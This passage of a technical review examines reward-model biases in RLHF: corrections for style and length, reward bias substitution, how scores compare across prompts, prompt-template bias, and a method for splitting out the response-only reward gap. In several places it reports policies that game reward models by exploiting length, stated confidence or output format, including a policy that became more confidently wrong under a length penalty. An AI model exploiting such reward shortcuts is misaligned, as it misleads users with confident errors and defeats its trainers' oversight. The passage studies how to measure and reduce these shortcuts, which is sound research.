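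On RM-Bench, PRISM scored 71.0 overall, compared with 70.1 for the next best model. The scores it gave the benchmark's responses barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy, while a plain model's scores correlated strongly with length. But on the hard pairs, where the worse response has the more attractive length or formatting, PRISM ranked only 46.9% correctly, below chance. Style evidently still misled the model on these pairs, despite the near-zero correlation over the whole benchmark.

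They also used the reward models to select the best of eight responses and to label data for direct preference optimization. The resulting policies had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those from a plain reward model and two other corrections, and their responses were of moderate length. This is evidence that the policy also benefits, although a win rate doesn't measure whether the policy developed another bias.

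Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, instead reduce the influence of pairs whose ranking depends on surface features. Before training, rules rewrite each chosen response to remove things like formatting, wordiness and stock phrases while keeping its content. During training, the current reward model scores both versions. The pair's sensitivity, s, is the average change in its gap plus a penalty for each rewrite that scores below the rejected response. The loss for the pair is then multiplied by

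max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose a pair's gap falls from 1.5 to 0.9 when the rewrite removes the headings and bold type. The pair's sensitivity is 0.6, so it keeps 40% of its weight. If the gap instead falls below zero, the change alone exceeds 1.5, and the pair keeps the minimum of 10%.

The penalty is meant to count reversed preferences, but the formula also applies it when the original response already scored below the rejected one. So pairs the model ranked wrongly from the start also lose weight, although they may be the ones it can learn the most from.

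Liu and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | 4B, plain loss | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, plain loss | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

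The gains are largest where style favours the wrong response, as we would expect if the method weakens shortcuts. But the smaller model's accuracy on the hard pairs rose only to chance. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy with either model.

Accuracy on the hard pairs depended on when the weights were calculated. Calculating them once, before training, gave 38.5%, lower than the plain loss achieved. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and updating them throughout training gave 50.0%. This suggests that whether a model learns a shortcut from a pair depends on what it has learned so far as well as on the pair's features.

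Neither method accounts for whether the prompt called for the feature. If a user asks for a table, removing the table should lower the score. DynaCF would treat the lower score as a sign of a shortcut and reduce the pair's weight, unless its checks had rejected the rewrite. The model would then learn less from the kind of pair that shows why the prompt matters.

### Does correcting one bias strengthen another?

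Surface features tend to occur together. Hedging a claim takes extra words, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging. Earlier studies that Lamparth and colleagues review found that reward models give higher scores to confident responses, even when the responses differ only in stated confidence. A policy that can no longer raise its score through length may therefore raise it by sounding more certain. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

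They tested it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy, using a public reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens as the reward. They did four runs for each value of λ.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
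| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Under the strong penalty, the policy gave more wrong answers and stated slightly more confidence in them. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without a penalty caused none of this, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, did not clearly change.

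The experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of correcting inflated length. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and the medium penalty brought them back to about their original length. At that setting, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from noise. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty made responses much shorter than they were before training.

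The result shows that a length penalty can do harm that a multiple-choice test misses, but it doesn't establish that the policy replaced length with confidence as a way to earn reward. Confidence rose by 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the damage was lost accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the policy refused more questions, or whether the reward model gave the trained policy more credit for confidence. They note that they tested only one combination of data, reward model and policy.

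They also measured a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The users described conflicts in which Reddit readers judged them to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty might therefore favour flattery in such cases. But when they used each model's separate verdict on who was at fault, they found no reliable link with length.

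### Corrections that look successful on the wrong comparison

A correction can also fail on the feature it targets. Lamparth and colleagues applied two published length corrections to five reward models and used each model to pick the best of 64 responses. The first, calibration, estimates how the score rises with length over many prompts and subtracts that trend. The second, projection, finds a direction in the final hidden state that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it. The table shows the absolute value of each correlation, averaged over the five models.

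| | No correction | Calibration | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-length correlation within a prompt, chat | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Score-length correlation within a prompt, mathematics | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Calibration cut the average correlation across all chat prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but within a prompt it often reversed the preference or made it stronger. The within-prompt effect matters for best-of-N, which compares only responses to the same prompt. PRISM's penalty R could have the same weakness, because it measures correlations over a batch that mixes prompts.

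Projection, which uses responses to the same prompt, did better. For four of the five reward models, its selections won 51.5% to 54.4% of length-corrected comparisons with the uncorrected selections. For the fifth, they won 46.2%. Almost all of the small average gain in mathematics came from the oldest model. Correcting a single bias can therefore help, but the effect varies between reward models.

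The correlations without a correction are also far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured within prompts in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and policies, so the difference doesn't directly measure progress, but a strong preference for length isn't inevitable.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't guarantee that the correction will help a policy. They construct four starting policies for the same reward model, correction and test set, so the test results are identical in all four cases, even for an evaluator who knows the true quality of each response. After optimisation, one policy improves cleanly, another improves but picks up a second bias, a third exchanges one bias for another without improving, and the fourth gets worse. The proof shows that these outcomes are possible but doesn't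 show how common they are.

Researchers can only tell them apart by comparing policies trained with and without the correction, measuring both real quality and the biases that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of this. Penalising several features at once, as PRISM does, leaves a policy fewer features to exploit, but it can still exploit one that isn't penalised.

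## Can scores be compared between prompts?

The Bradley-Terry loss compares scores only under the same prompt, so it doesn't determine c(x), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. A response that scores 3 under one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 under another. The table gives four invented scores, before and after adding 5 to both scores under the second prompt.

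| Prompt | Response | Score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate "good morning" into French. | Bonjour. | 3 | 3 |
| Translate "good morning" into French. | Buongiorno. | 1 | 1 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra. | 2 | 7 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney. | −1 | 4 |

The reward gaps are 2 and 3 in both columns, so the rankings and the average loss of 0.088 stay the same. A cut-off of 1.5 keeps only the two correct responses before the shift, but also keeps the incorrect "Sydney." afterwards. Raising the cut-off to 3.5 to keep two responses again makes the selection worse, because it removes the correct "Bonjour." and still keeps "Sydney."

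### Where the shift matters

A shift like this affects any decision that compares responses to different prompts. Developers who filter training data may keep the highest-scoring 30% of a large pool, or everything above a fixed score, and c(x) can change which responses they keep. The shift doesn't affect best-of-N, which compares only responses to the same prompt. It also cancels when developers compare two policies' average scores on the same prompts, because each prompt adds the same amount to both averages.

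In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on how the algorithm processes the scores. For a policy π, the average contribution of c(x) to the basic policy-gradient update is

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) c(x) = c(x) ∇ Σ π(y|x) = 0,

where the sums run over all possible responses y. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. The free part of the score therefore doesn't change the direction of the update on average, but it adds noise when the policy samples only a few responses.

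Normalising rewards over a batch of mixed prompts doesn't remove this noise. After the shift, the four scores average 3.75. Subtracting that average leaves "Bonjour." at −0.75 and "Sydney." at +0.25, so the update makes the correct response less likely and the wrong one more likely. Many implementations also divide by the batch's standard deviation, which the shift raises from 1.48 to 2.17, shrinking every reward gap by about a third.

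Subtracting each prompt's own average avoids both problems. "Bonjour." then gets +1 and "Sydney." gets −1.5, with or without the shift. GRPO does this. So does the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, but the average it subtracts from each response's score covers only the other responses to the same prompt.

### Selecting from a pool of prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to test the first kind of decision. The protocol takes a pool of responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and measures the quality of the selection with labels that the reward model didn't produce. It reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

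The main pool came from the validation set of HelpSteer and contained 378 prompts with four responses each. One annotator had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 30% of the pool left 454 responses. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. Selecting by the scores of each of six public reward models gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33, so these scores carry information that holds across prompts.

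These selections fell short of the maximum mostly because of how many responses the models kept for each prompt. Changing only those numbers, and not the rankings within prompts, could have raised the averages by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06. These figures probably overstate the possible gain in real quality, because each rating came from a single annotator and the maximum is calculated as if every generous rating were correct.

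Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts. This share is near 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike in score than responses to different prompts, and 1 if all responses to a prompt score the same. On HelpSteer2, the share for the six models ranged from 0.34 to 0.64, while for the human ratings it was −0.01. (The estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance.)

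The models' scores seem to reflect differences between prompts that people's ratings don't, perhaps partly because of how HelpSteer2 collected its ratings. Its annotators rated both responses to a prompt as part of one task, and may have rated each partly by comparison with the other, which would hide real differences between prompts. On HelpSteer, where annotators rated responses independently, the human share was 0.26, still below the 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 models and language-model judges. Noise in the ratings explains part of this difference. Correcting for it raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes a single annotator to be.

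The Bradley-Terry loss alone also doesn't explain the large shares. On HelpSteer2, the three models trained on ratings had shares of 0.34 to 0.57, overlapping with the range of 0.45 to 0.64 for the three trained on preference pairs. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, the shares stayed between 0.44 and 0.59. Responses to the same prompt tend to share a topic and a style, so they can get similar scores even when the model doesn't see the prompt.

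However, those differences were useful only when the model was given the original prompts. The correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating on HelpSteer was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts, compared with −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

### Training the average score

To test whether training can improve selection across prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed one term in a regression loss. Ordinary regression penalises the squared difference between each score and its rating. For a group of responses to one prompt, the average penalty splits into two terms:

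(variance of the errors within the prompt) + (average score − average rating)².

Suppose two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and scores of 1 and −1. Both errors are −3. The first term is 0 because the gap between the scores equals the gap between the ratings. The second term is 9 because the scores are 3 points too low on average. A loss with only the first term would be 0 for these scores and, like the Bradley-Terry loss, would not determine c(x).

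They trained Qwen3 models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. One version used the full loss, another left out the second term, and a third swapped the average ratings between prompts, so that the second term pulled the scores towards the wrong averages. All three had the same starting weights, data order and number of updates. The table gives averages over five runs on 1,123 new prompts. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.85.

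| Target for the average score | Selected rating, 0.6B | Within-prompt accuracy, 0.6B | Selected rating, 1.7B | Within-prompt accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average rating | 3.30 | 73.4% | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Another prompt's average | 3.18 | 73.7% | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.20 | 74.2% | 3.23 | 76.1% |

The model with the correct averages selected better responses in every run at both sizes. But the model without a target for the average had the highest within-prompt accuracy, so a developer choosing between them with a benchmark such as RewardBench would pick the one that is worse for filtering. The accuracy differences are below 1 percentage point, so there is little sign that training the average score harms the rankings.

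A second set of models was trained on the HelpSteer2 pairs, which allows a comparison with the Bradley-Terry loss. The responses selected by the 1.7-billion-parameter models had an average rating of 3.22 with the full regression loss, 3.16 without a target for the average, and 3.04 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. These models ranked 68.1%, 65.0% and 66.8% of pairs correctly, respectively, so here the full loss also had the highest within-prompt accuracy.

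The free prompt-only part, c(x), explains at most part of the Bradley-Terry model's deficit of 0.18 points. Removing the target for the average from the regression loss also leaves c(x) free, and it lowered the regression model's figure by only 0.06 points. The remaining 0.12 points must have other causes. One may be that the Bradley-Terry loss lacks information about how far apart the ratings were, but adding a margin based on the ratings raised the Bradley-Terry figure only to 3.07. The separate tuning of the two losses may also contribute.

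### Subtracting the average score

If c(x) were only noise, removing it should improve selection across prompts. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write twelve reference responses to each HelpSteer prompt, then subtracted the average score of these references from the score of every rated response to that prompt. This subtraction, called centring, can't change any ranking within a prompt.

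| Reward model | Trained on | Selected rating, original scores | Change after centring | Share of selection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | preference pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | preference pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | preference pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
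| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

Centring made all six selections worse. Selection got worse whether it kept 10% of the pool or 70%, and also when two closed language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, supplied the scores. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the responses that centring added had an average rating of 2.65, while those it removed averaged 3.31.

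Centring did this by spreading the selection more evenly across prompts. With centring, 29 to 102 fewer of the selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated. Some prompts are easier to answer well than others, so evening out the selection replaces good responses to easy prompts with weaker responses to hard ones.

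The original scores must therefore contain useful information about the differences between prompts. For a given way of writing the references, their expected score depends only on the prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain it. But the values the models learned weren't arbitrary. A predictor that gave all responses to a prompt the same value still selected responses with average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15, even though it couldn't rank responses to the same prompt. For both Skywork models, this was better than selecting by the centred scores.

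The models trained without a target for the average provide more direct evidence. When this version was trained again on HelpSteer2 pairs, its selection fell from 3.18 to 3.02 after centring. The level of a prompt's scores was therefore informative, even though the loss never rewarded getting it right. The version trained on the wrong averages lost only 0.07 points after centring, as we would expect if that training had already damaged the information in the level.

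A likely reason is that the network uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns to subtract 2 points for a factual error because errors separate chosen from rejected responses, it will also give low scores to a prompt's responses when all of them contain errors, even though the loss doesn't require this.

This explanation also means that centring removes more than c(x), because the references' average score also includes the average of their response-only and matching parts. To get closer to c(x), Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored one stock reply under every HelpSteer2 prompt. Its scores had correlations of only −0.30 to 0.40 with the average scores of the real responses. Much of the useful difference between prompts may therefore come from the quality of their responses.

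The result held fairly well on other data. On IFEval prompts, where a program checks whether a response follows the instructions, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On summaries of news articles, it lowered the share of important facts in the selected summaries for five of the six models, although the drop was clear for only four.

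A shared cut-off still has problems. A cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. The responses it kept there had average ratings of about 3.2 to 3.4, so quality stayed roughly steady although the share kept did not. The scores can also disadvantage some kinds of prompt. On HelpSteer2, every public model tested scored responses to longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings barely differed.

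Better selection also hasn't yet produced a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one policy on data filtered by the original scores and another on data filtered by centred scores, and found no difference between them. But neither policy clearly beat the model it started from, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

### Regression on ratings or Bradley-Terry?

Comparing the two kinds of training fairly requires both ratings and preferences for the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released such data. Annotators first rated two responses to a prompt from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then recorded which response they preferred and how strongly. Removing ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed left 6,766 pairs for training.

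Preference labels and helpfulness ratings mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in ratings. But annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating. Preferences can therefore record differences between responses to the same prompt that a five-point scale misses, while ratings place each response on a common scale.

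Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model trained by regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The table shows the results of training with the Bradley-Terry loss, starting from either the original language model or the finished regression model.

| Bradley-Terry loss | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
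| Margin set by preference strength | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Multiplied by preference strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

They conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, and that combining the two methods works best. The order seems to matter, because regression that started from a Bradley-Terry model reached only 92.2. The type of label also matters. When they made preference pairs from the ratings instead of using the recorded preferences, the second stage of training reached 92.9, no better than regression alone.

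Differences of about a point are weak evidence here, because Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model. RewardBench also measures only within-prompt accuracy, so the comparison can't show which kind of training makes scores more comparable between prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that regression does, based on the scale of the scores. Regression scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave the benchmark's responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a score of −15 was about as likely to be chosen as rejected.

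They infer from this that developers can filter data with a fixed threshold only if they use a regression model, and should use Bradley-Terry scores only to choose among responses to the same prompt. The selection experiments support the preference for regression but not such a strict rule. In the matched training on HelpSteer2 pairs, the Bradley-Terry model's selection was 0.21 points better than random, compared with 0.39 for regression. That is about half the improvement, even though the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't train scores to be comparable between prompts.

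Wang and colleagues also trained policies with their best reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the score was 55.7 before training, 58.6 after PPO and 85.0 after leave-one-out REINFORCE. They suspect that the difference comes from the baseline, the amount each algorithm subtracts from the reward. PPO predicts it with a second network, which can be wrong, whereas the leave-one-out average removes c(x) exactly. But REINFORCE also sampled four times as many responses per training step, which could also explain some of the difference.

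### When the shift follows the format

So far the shift has depended only on the prompt. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues argue that a reward model reading a concatenated input can easily attach the shift to the response instead. Suppose every request for a technical article gets a technical article, and every request for an advertisement gets an advertisement. If the model adds 3 points to every technical article, the loss is the same whether those points come from the request or from the article format, because both responses in each pair share the request and the format, so the points cancel.

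The difference appears when the policy answers a request for an advertisement with a technical article. If the points are tied to the request, the article doesn't get them. If they are tied to the format, they become part of g(y), and the article can score higher than a proper advertisement. Reinforcement learning may then teach the policy to write articles whatever the user asks for. Wang and colleagues call this prompt-template bias, and report that policies drifted towards one format when they used RLHF in commercial products.

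One study built a data set of 50,000 prompt-response pairs in 20 formats and used it to train a plain reward model from Llama-2-7b. GPT-4 then wrote responses to the same prompt in several formats. When the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the reward model gave a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15, which is almost a tie. But when the prompt asked for a journal entry about the night sky, it ranked the technical article last of five formats. The first example shows that the model can score the wrong format above the requested one, but these examples don't show how often that happens.

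Their correction, prompt bias calibration (PBC), adds a second linear head that reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicts a value C. Training adds the term

η × [(r(x, y⁺) − C)² + (r(x, y⁻) − C)²]

to the Bradley-Terry loss, with η = 0.05, so that C approaches the average score for the prompt. During PPO, the reward is the score minus C. An extended version, LPBC, also separates out the part of the score that follows response length.

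With PBC, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76, which is the right order. The extra loss term must have caused this change by altering the reward model itself, because subtracting the same C from both scores can't reorder them. It does this partly by limiting the gap between scores. If C equals the average of the two scores, the term adds η × d²/2 to the loss for a gap d, and the loss for a pair whose label never varies is lowest at a gap of about 2.1.

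For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on a public data set of general conversations and used them to train policies with PPO. The table includes ODIN, an earlier method of correcting for length. MMLU tests the policy's knowledge, DROP tests its reading comprehension, and MT-Bench scores its conversations out of 10. The last two columns give the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench.

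| Reward model | MMLU | DROP | MT-Bench | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 43.8 | 29.5 | 3.09 | 89.7% | 41.9% |
| PBC | 43.8 | 31.6 | 2.98 | 74.0% | 34.4% |
| ODIN | 42.3 | 29.8 | 3.12 | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| ODIN with PBC | 45.6 | 32.0 | 3.21 | 89.1% | 40.4% |
| LPBC | 45.9 | 31.6 | 3.67 | 88.2% | 45.4% |

PBC alone improved reading comprehension but lowered the MT-Bench score, and it reduced the reward model's accuracy on chat by almost 16 percentage points. Scores on MMLU and MT-Bench improved only when PBC was combined with a length correction. None of these benchmarks measures how often the policy writes in the wrong format, which was the problem PBC was meant to solve. Subtracting C doesn't conflict with the finding that centring harms data selection, because the responses a policy could write to one prompt compete only with each other.

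## Can the response-only part be measured and held down?

At NeurIPS 2025, Mao and colleagues presented a training method that tries to measure and limit the response-only part of the reward. It scores each pair of responses under other prompts to estimate how much of their reward gap comes from the responses alone, so it doesn't need a second reward model. It then trains mainly on pairs where that amount is small.

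On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues describe the response-only gap as the model's preference when the prompt is unknown, and the matching gap as what knowing the prompt adds.

### Turning the split into a definition

To make this precise, they treat every preference as the toss of a weighted coin. The definition uses four such coins.

| Coin | Probability of landing on the chosen response |
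|---|---|
| Full preference | σ(reward gap under the pair's own prompt) |
| Prompt-blind preference | average of σ(reward gap) over the prompts that could have produced these two responses |
| Response-only part | σ(response-only gap) |
| Matching part | σ(matching gap) |

Two conditions link the coins through mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one coin's result from another's. It is zero if the coins are independent.

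The first condition is that the matching coin shares no information with the prompt-blind coin. Otherwise the matching part would still contain some of the preference that the model computes without the prompt. The second condition is that the response-only coin shares as much information with the prompt-blind coin as with the full coin. If it shared more with the full coin, it would contain information that could come only from the prompt.

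These conditions have a useless solution. If the matching gap is plus infinity and the response-only gap is minus infinity for every pair, each coin always lands the same way. All the mutual information is then zero and both conditions hold, but the split doesn't describe the reward model.

Mao and colleagues rule this out by choosing, among the splits that meet both conditions, one that maximises the entropy of the matching coin. Entropy measures how unpredictable a result is, and is zero for a coin that always lands the same way and highest for a fair one.

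They prove that the second condition holds whenever the response-only gap depends only on the responses. The first condition holds, and the entropy is at its maximum, if the matching coin is fair on average for every pair of responses. With d now standing for the response-only gap, this means

average over plausible prompts of σ(reward gap − d) = 1/2.

The information-theoretic conditions apply to the data set as a whole, so they allow other solutions too. If the model has the same prompt-blind preference on two pairs, the matching coin could average 40% on one and 60% on the other without breaking either condition or lowering the entropy. Requiring 50% for every pair is the simplest choice, and a program can apply it to one pair at a time.

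### Finding d by binary search

Raising d lowers σ(reward gap − d) under every prompt, so it also lowers the average. A program can therefore find d by binary search. It tries the midpoint of an interval, keeps the upper half if the average is above 1/2 and the lower half if it is below, and repeats.

Suppose a pair has a gap of 3 under its own prompt, 1 under a second prompt and −1 under a third. The first prompt has a weight of 0.5 and the others have 0.25 each. The response-only part of the gap must lie between the smallest gap and the largest, so the search starts at their midpoint, 1.

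| Value of d tried | Weighted average of σ(gap − d) | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | up |
| 2 | 0.445 | down |
| 1.5 | 0.522 | up |
| 1.75 | 0.484 | down |
| 1.625 | 0.503 | up |

The search settles at a d of about 1.65, so 1.65 of the original gap of 3 counts as response-only and the remaining 1.35 as matching. An ordinary weighted average of the three gaps would be 1.5. The result is higher because the sigmoid limits how far the gap of −1 can pull it down, so d behaves like something between a mean and a median.

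If the gap were 3 under all three prompts, d would also be 3 and the matching part would be 0. We should expect this, because changing the prompt wouldn't change the model's preference.

### Which prompts count?

The average covers the prompts that could plausibly have led to these two responses. By Bayes' rule, a prompt's weight should be proportional to how common the prompt is, multiplied by the probability that it would lead to both responses. Mao and colleagues draw prompts at random from the data and reweight them by that probability, which they can calculate if they have access to the language model that wrote the responses.

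Often it isn't, and the method then uses a fixed guess, p, for the weight of the pair's own prompt. The other sampled prompts share the rest. (The paper's printed formula for this case leaves d out of the term for the other prompts, but the definition subtracts it under every prompt, as in the worked case.) The choice of p makes a large difference to the split of the same three gaps:

| Weight of the pair's own prompt, p | Response-only gap | Matching gap |
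|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.46 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The same reward model can therefore appear to rely mostly on the prompt or mostly on the response, depending on the value of p that the researcher picks. Comparing d across pairs or training stages makes sense only if p is fixed, and the absolute size of d means little unless we know p.

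Calculating the weights exactly might not help. Suppose each word of a 100-word response is on average 10% less likely under a wrong prompt than under the right one. The whole response is then about 38,000 times less likely (0.9¹⁰⁰), and the difference is even larger for a pair of responses. Unless the other prompts are close variants, the pair's own prompt would get nearly all the weight. That would put p near 1, and almost the whole gap would count as response-only, even for a model that uses the prompt well. A lower guess for p avoids this, but it is more a decision about how much the other prompts should count than an estimate of a probability.

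The paper never gives the value of p used in the experiments, or the number of other prompts sampled for each pair. Its appendices list only two settings as specific to the method, and both concern the threshold for selecting pairs. The code had not been released when the paper appeared. In the smaller experiments, p must have been below 1, because the plots show matching gaps that grow during training, and p = 1 would have made every matching gap zero.

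Mao and colleagues discuss one limitation themselves, which is that their split is additive. In an appendix, they consider multiplying the parts instead. The arithmetic still works with a product, because the matching gap is defined as whatever remains after subtracting d, but the meaning of the numbers can change.

Suppose a model scores a response by multiplying its general quality by its relevance, which is 1 for an on-topic response and 0.1 for an off-topic one. If two responses to the same prompt are both on-topic and differ in quality by 2, their scores differ by 2 under that prompt and by 0.2 under unrelated prompts. With p = 0.5, d is the average of these two gaps, 1.1, and the matching gap is the remaining 0.9. Almost half of the original gap therefore counts as matching, even though the same response scores higher under every one of these prompts.

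### Training on pairs with a small response-only gap

Mao and colleagues use d to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, the program samples a batch of pairs and calculates d for each one with the current reward model. A clustering method then splits the batch into two groups, one with small values of d and one with large values. The boundary between the groups fluctuates from batch to batch, so the program uses a moving average of recent boundaries as the threshold.

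Pairs below the threshold update the reward model through the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The others go back into the pool, where the program may draw them again. The model will have changed by then, so a pair that was above the threshold can fall below it. A limit on the number of returns stops the program from cycling endlessly through pairs with a large d.

The method adds computation at each step. With ten other prompts per pair, for example, the reward model calculates 22 scores instead of 2, although the extra scores don't need gradients. Training still took no more than 12 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

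The threshold applies to the signed value of d, so a pair with a d of −4 counts as small, which seems to conflict with the aim of keeping the response-only part close to zero in both directions. The reasoning is that a negative d means the model's general preference favours the rejected response, so an update on this pair helps whether it raises d, which weakens that preference, or raises the matching gap.

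For example, when the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, the plain loss teaches the model to prefer longer responses. Pairs where the shorter response won then have a negative d, and pairs where the longer one won have a larger d. If only length separates the two groups, the method updates only on pairs where the shorter response won, which pushes the length preference down. If the preference reversed, pairs where the longer response won would have the smaller d, and updating on them would push the preference back up. The preference should therefore stay close to zero.

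The same process would also hold back correct response-only preferences. A response that contains a false claim is usually worse under any prompt, so a large d can be justified when only the rejected response contains one. Mao and colleagues call large response-only gaps prejudice, but d can't distinguish prejudice from a sound general standard.

Wrong labels cause another problem. A good reward model may give a mislabelled pair a strongly negative d, and the program would then select that pair for an update, just as it would select one that corrects a bias.

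### Results on data with a known shortcut

The first tests used a language model with 1 billion parameters and two altered versions of SHP. For the length-biased version, Mao and colleagues kept all pairs in which the longer response won and added a quarter as many in which it lost, which produced the 80% imbalance described above. For the other version, they added records with reversed labels and a sentence asking for the longest or shortest possible response. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

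| Training data | Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased | Plain | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Length-biased | Small d first | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| With reversed labels | Plain | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| With reversed labels | Small d first | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Original records only | Plain | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |

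On the length-biased data, the average rose by 5.2 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 1 point between runs. The plots also support the explanation. Under plain training, d rose quickly for pairs where the longer response won and fell for the rest. With the method, d stayed near zero for both groups while their matching gaps grew.

On the data with reversed labels, the method recovered most of the accuracy lost to the extra records. (The printed average is 51.6, but the four category scores average 51.3.) More than half of the recovery came from the reasoning category.

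Mao and colleagues explain that the method prioritised the original records, whose preferences are harder to learn. That makes the result less clear as evidence about the prompt, because the appended sentence decides the label in the reversed records, and a model could get back to 52% by learning less from them. The plots show a positive matching gap for both kinds of record, which suggests that this didn't happen, but RewardBench doesn't test whether the model can follow a request for a short response.

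All these models were also weak. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, every model stayed close to 30% accuracy, while guessing would give 50%. The method reduced the small models' bias, but they were still unreliable.

### Results on ordinary preference data

The main tests used reward models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and unaltered data. The comparison includes RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy as a fraction, again over three runs.

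| Reward model and data | Plain | RRM | Small d first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, larger public set | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 7B, larger public set | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 8B, SHP | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 7B, SHP | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

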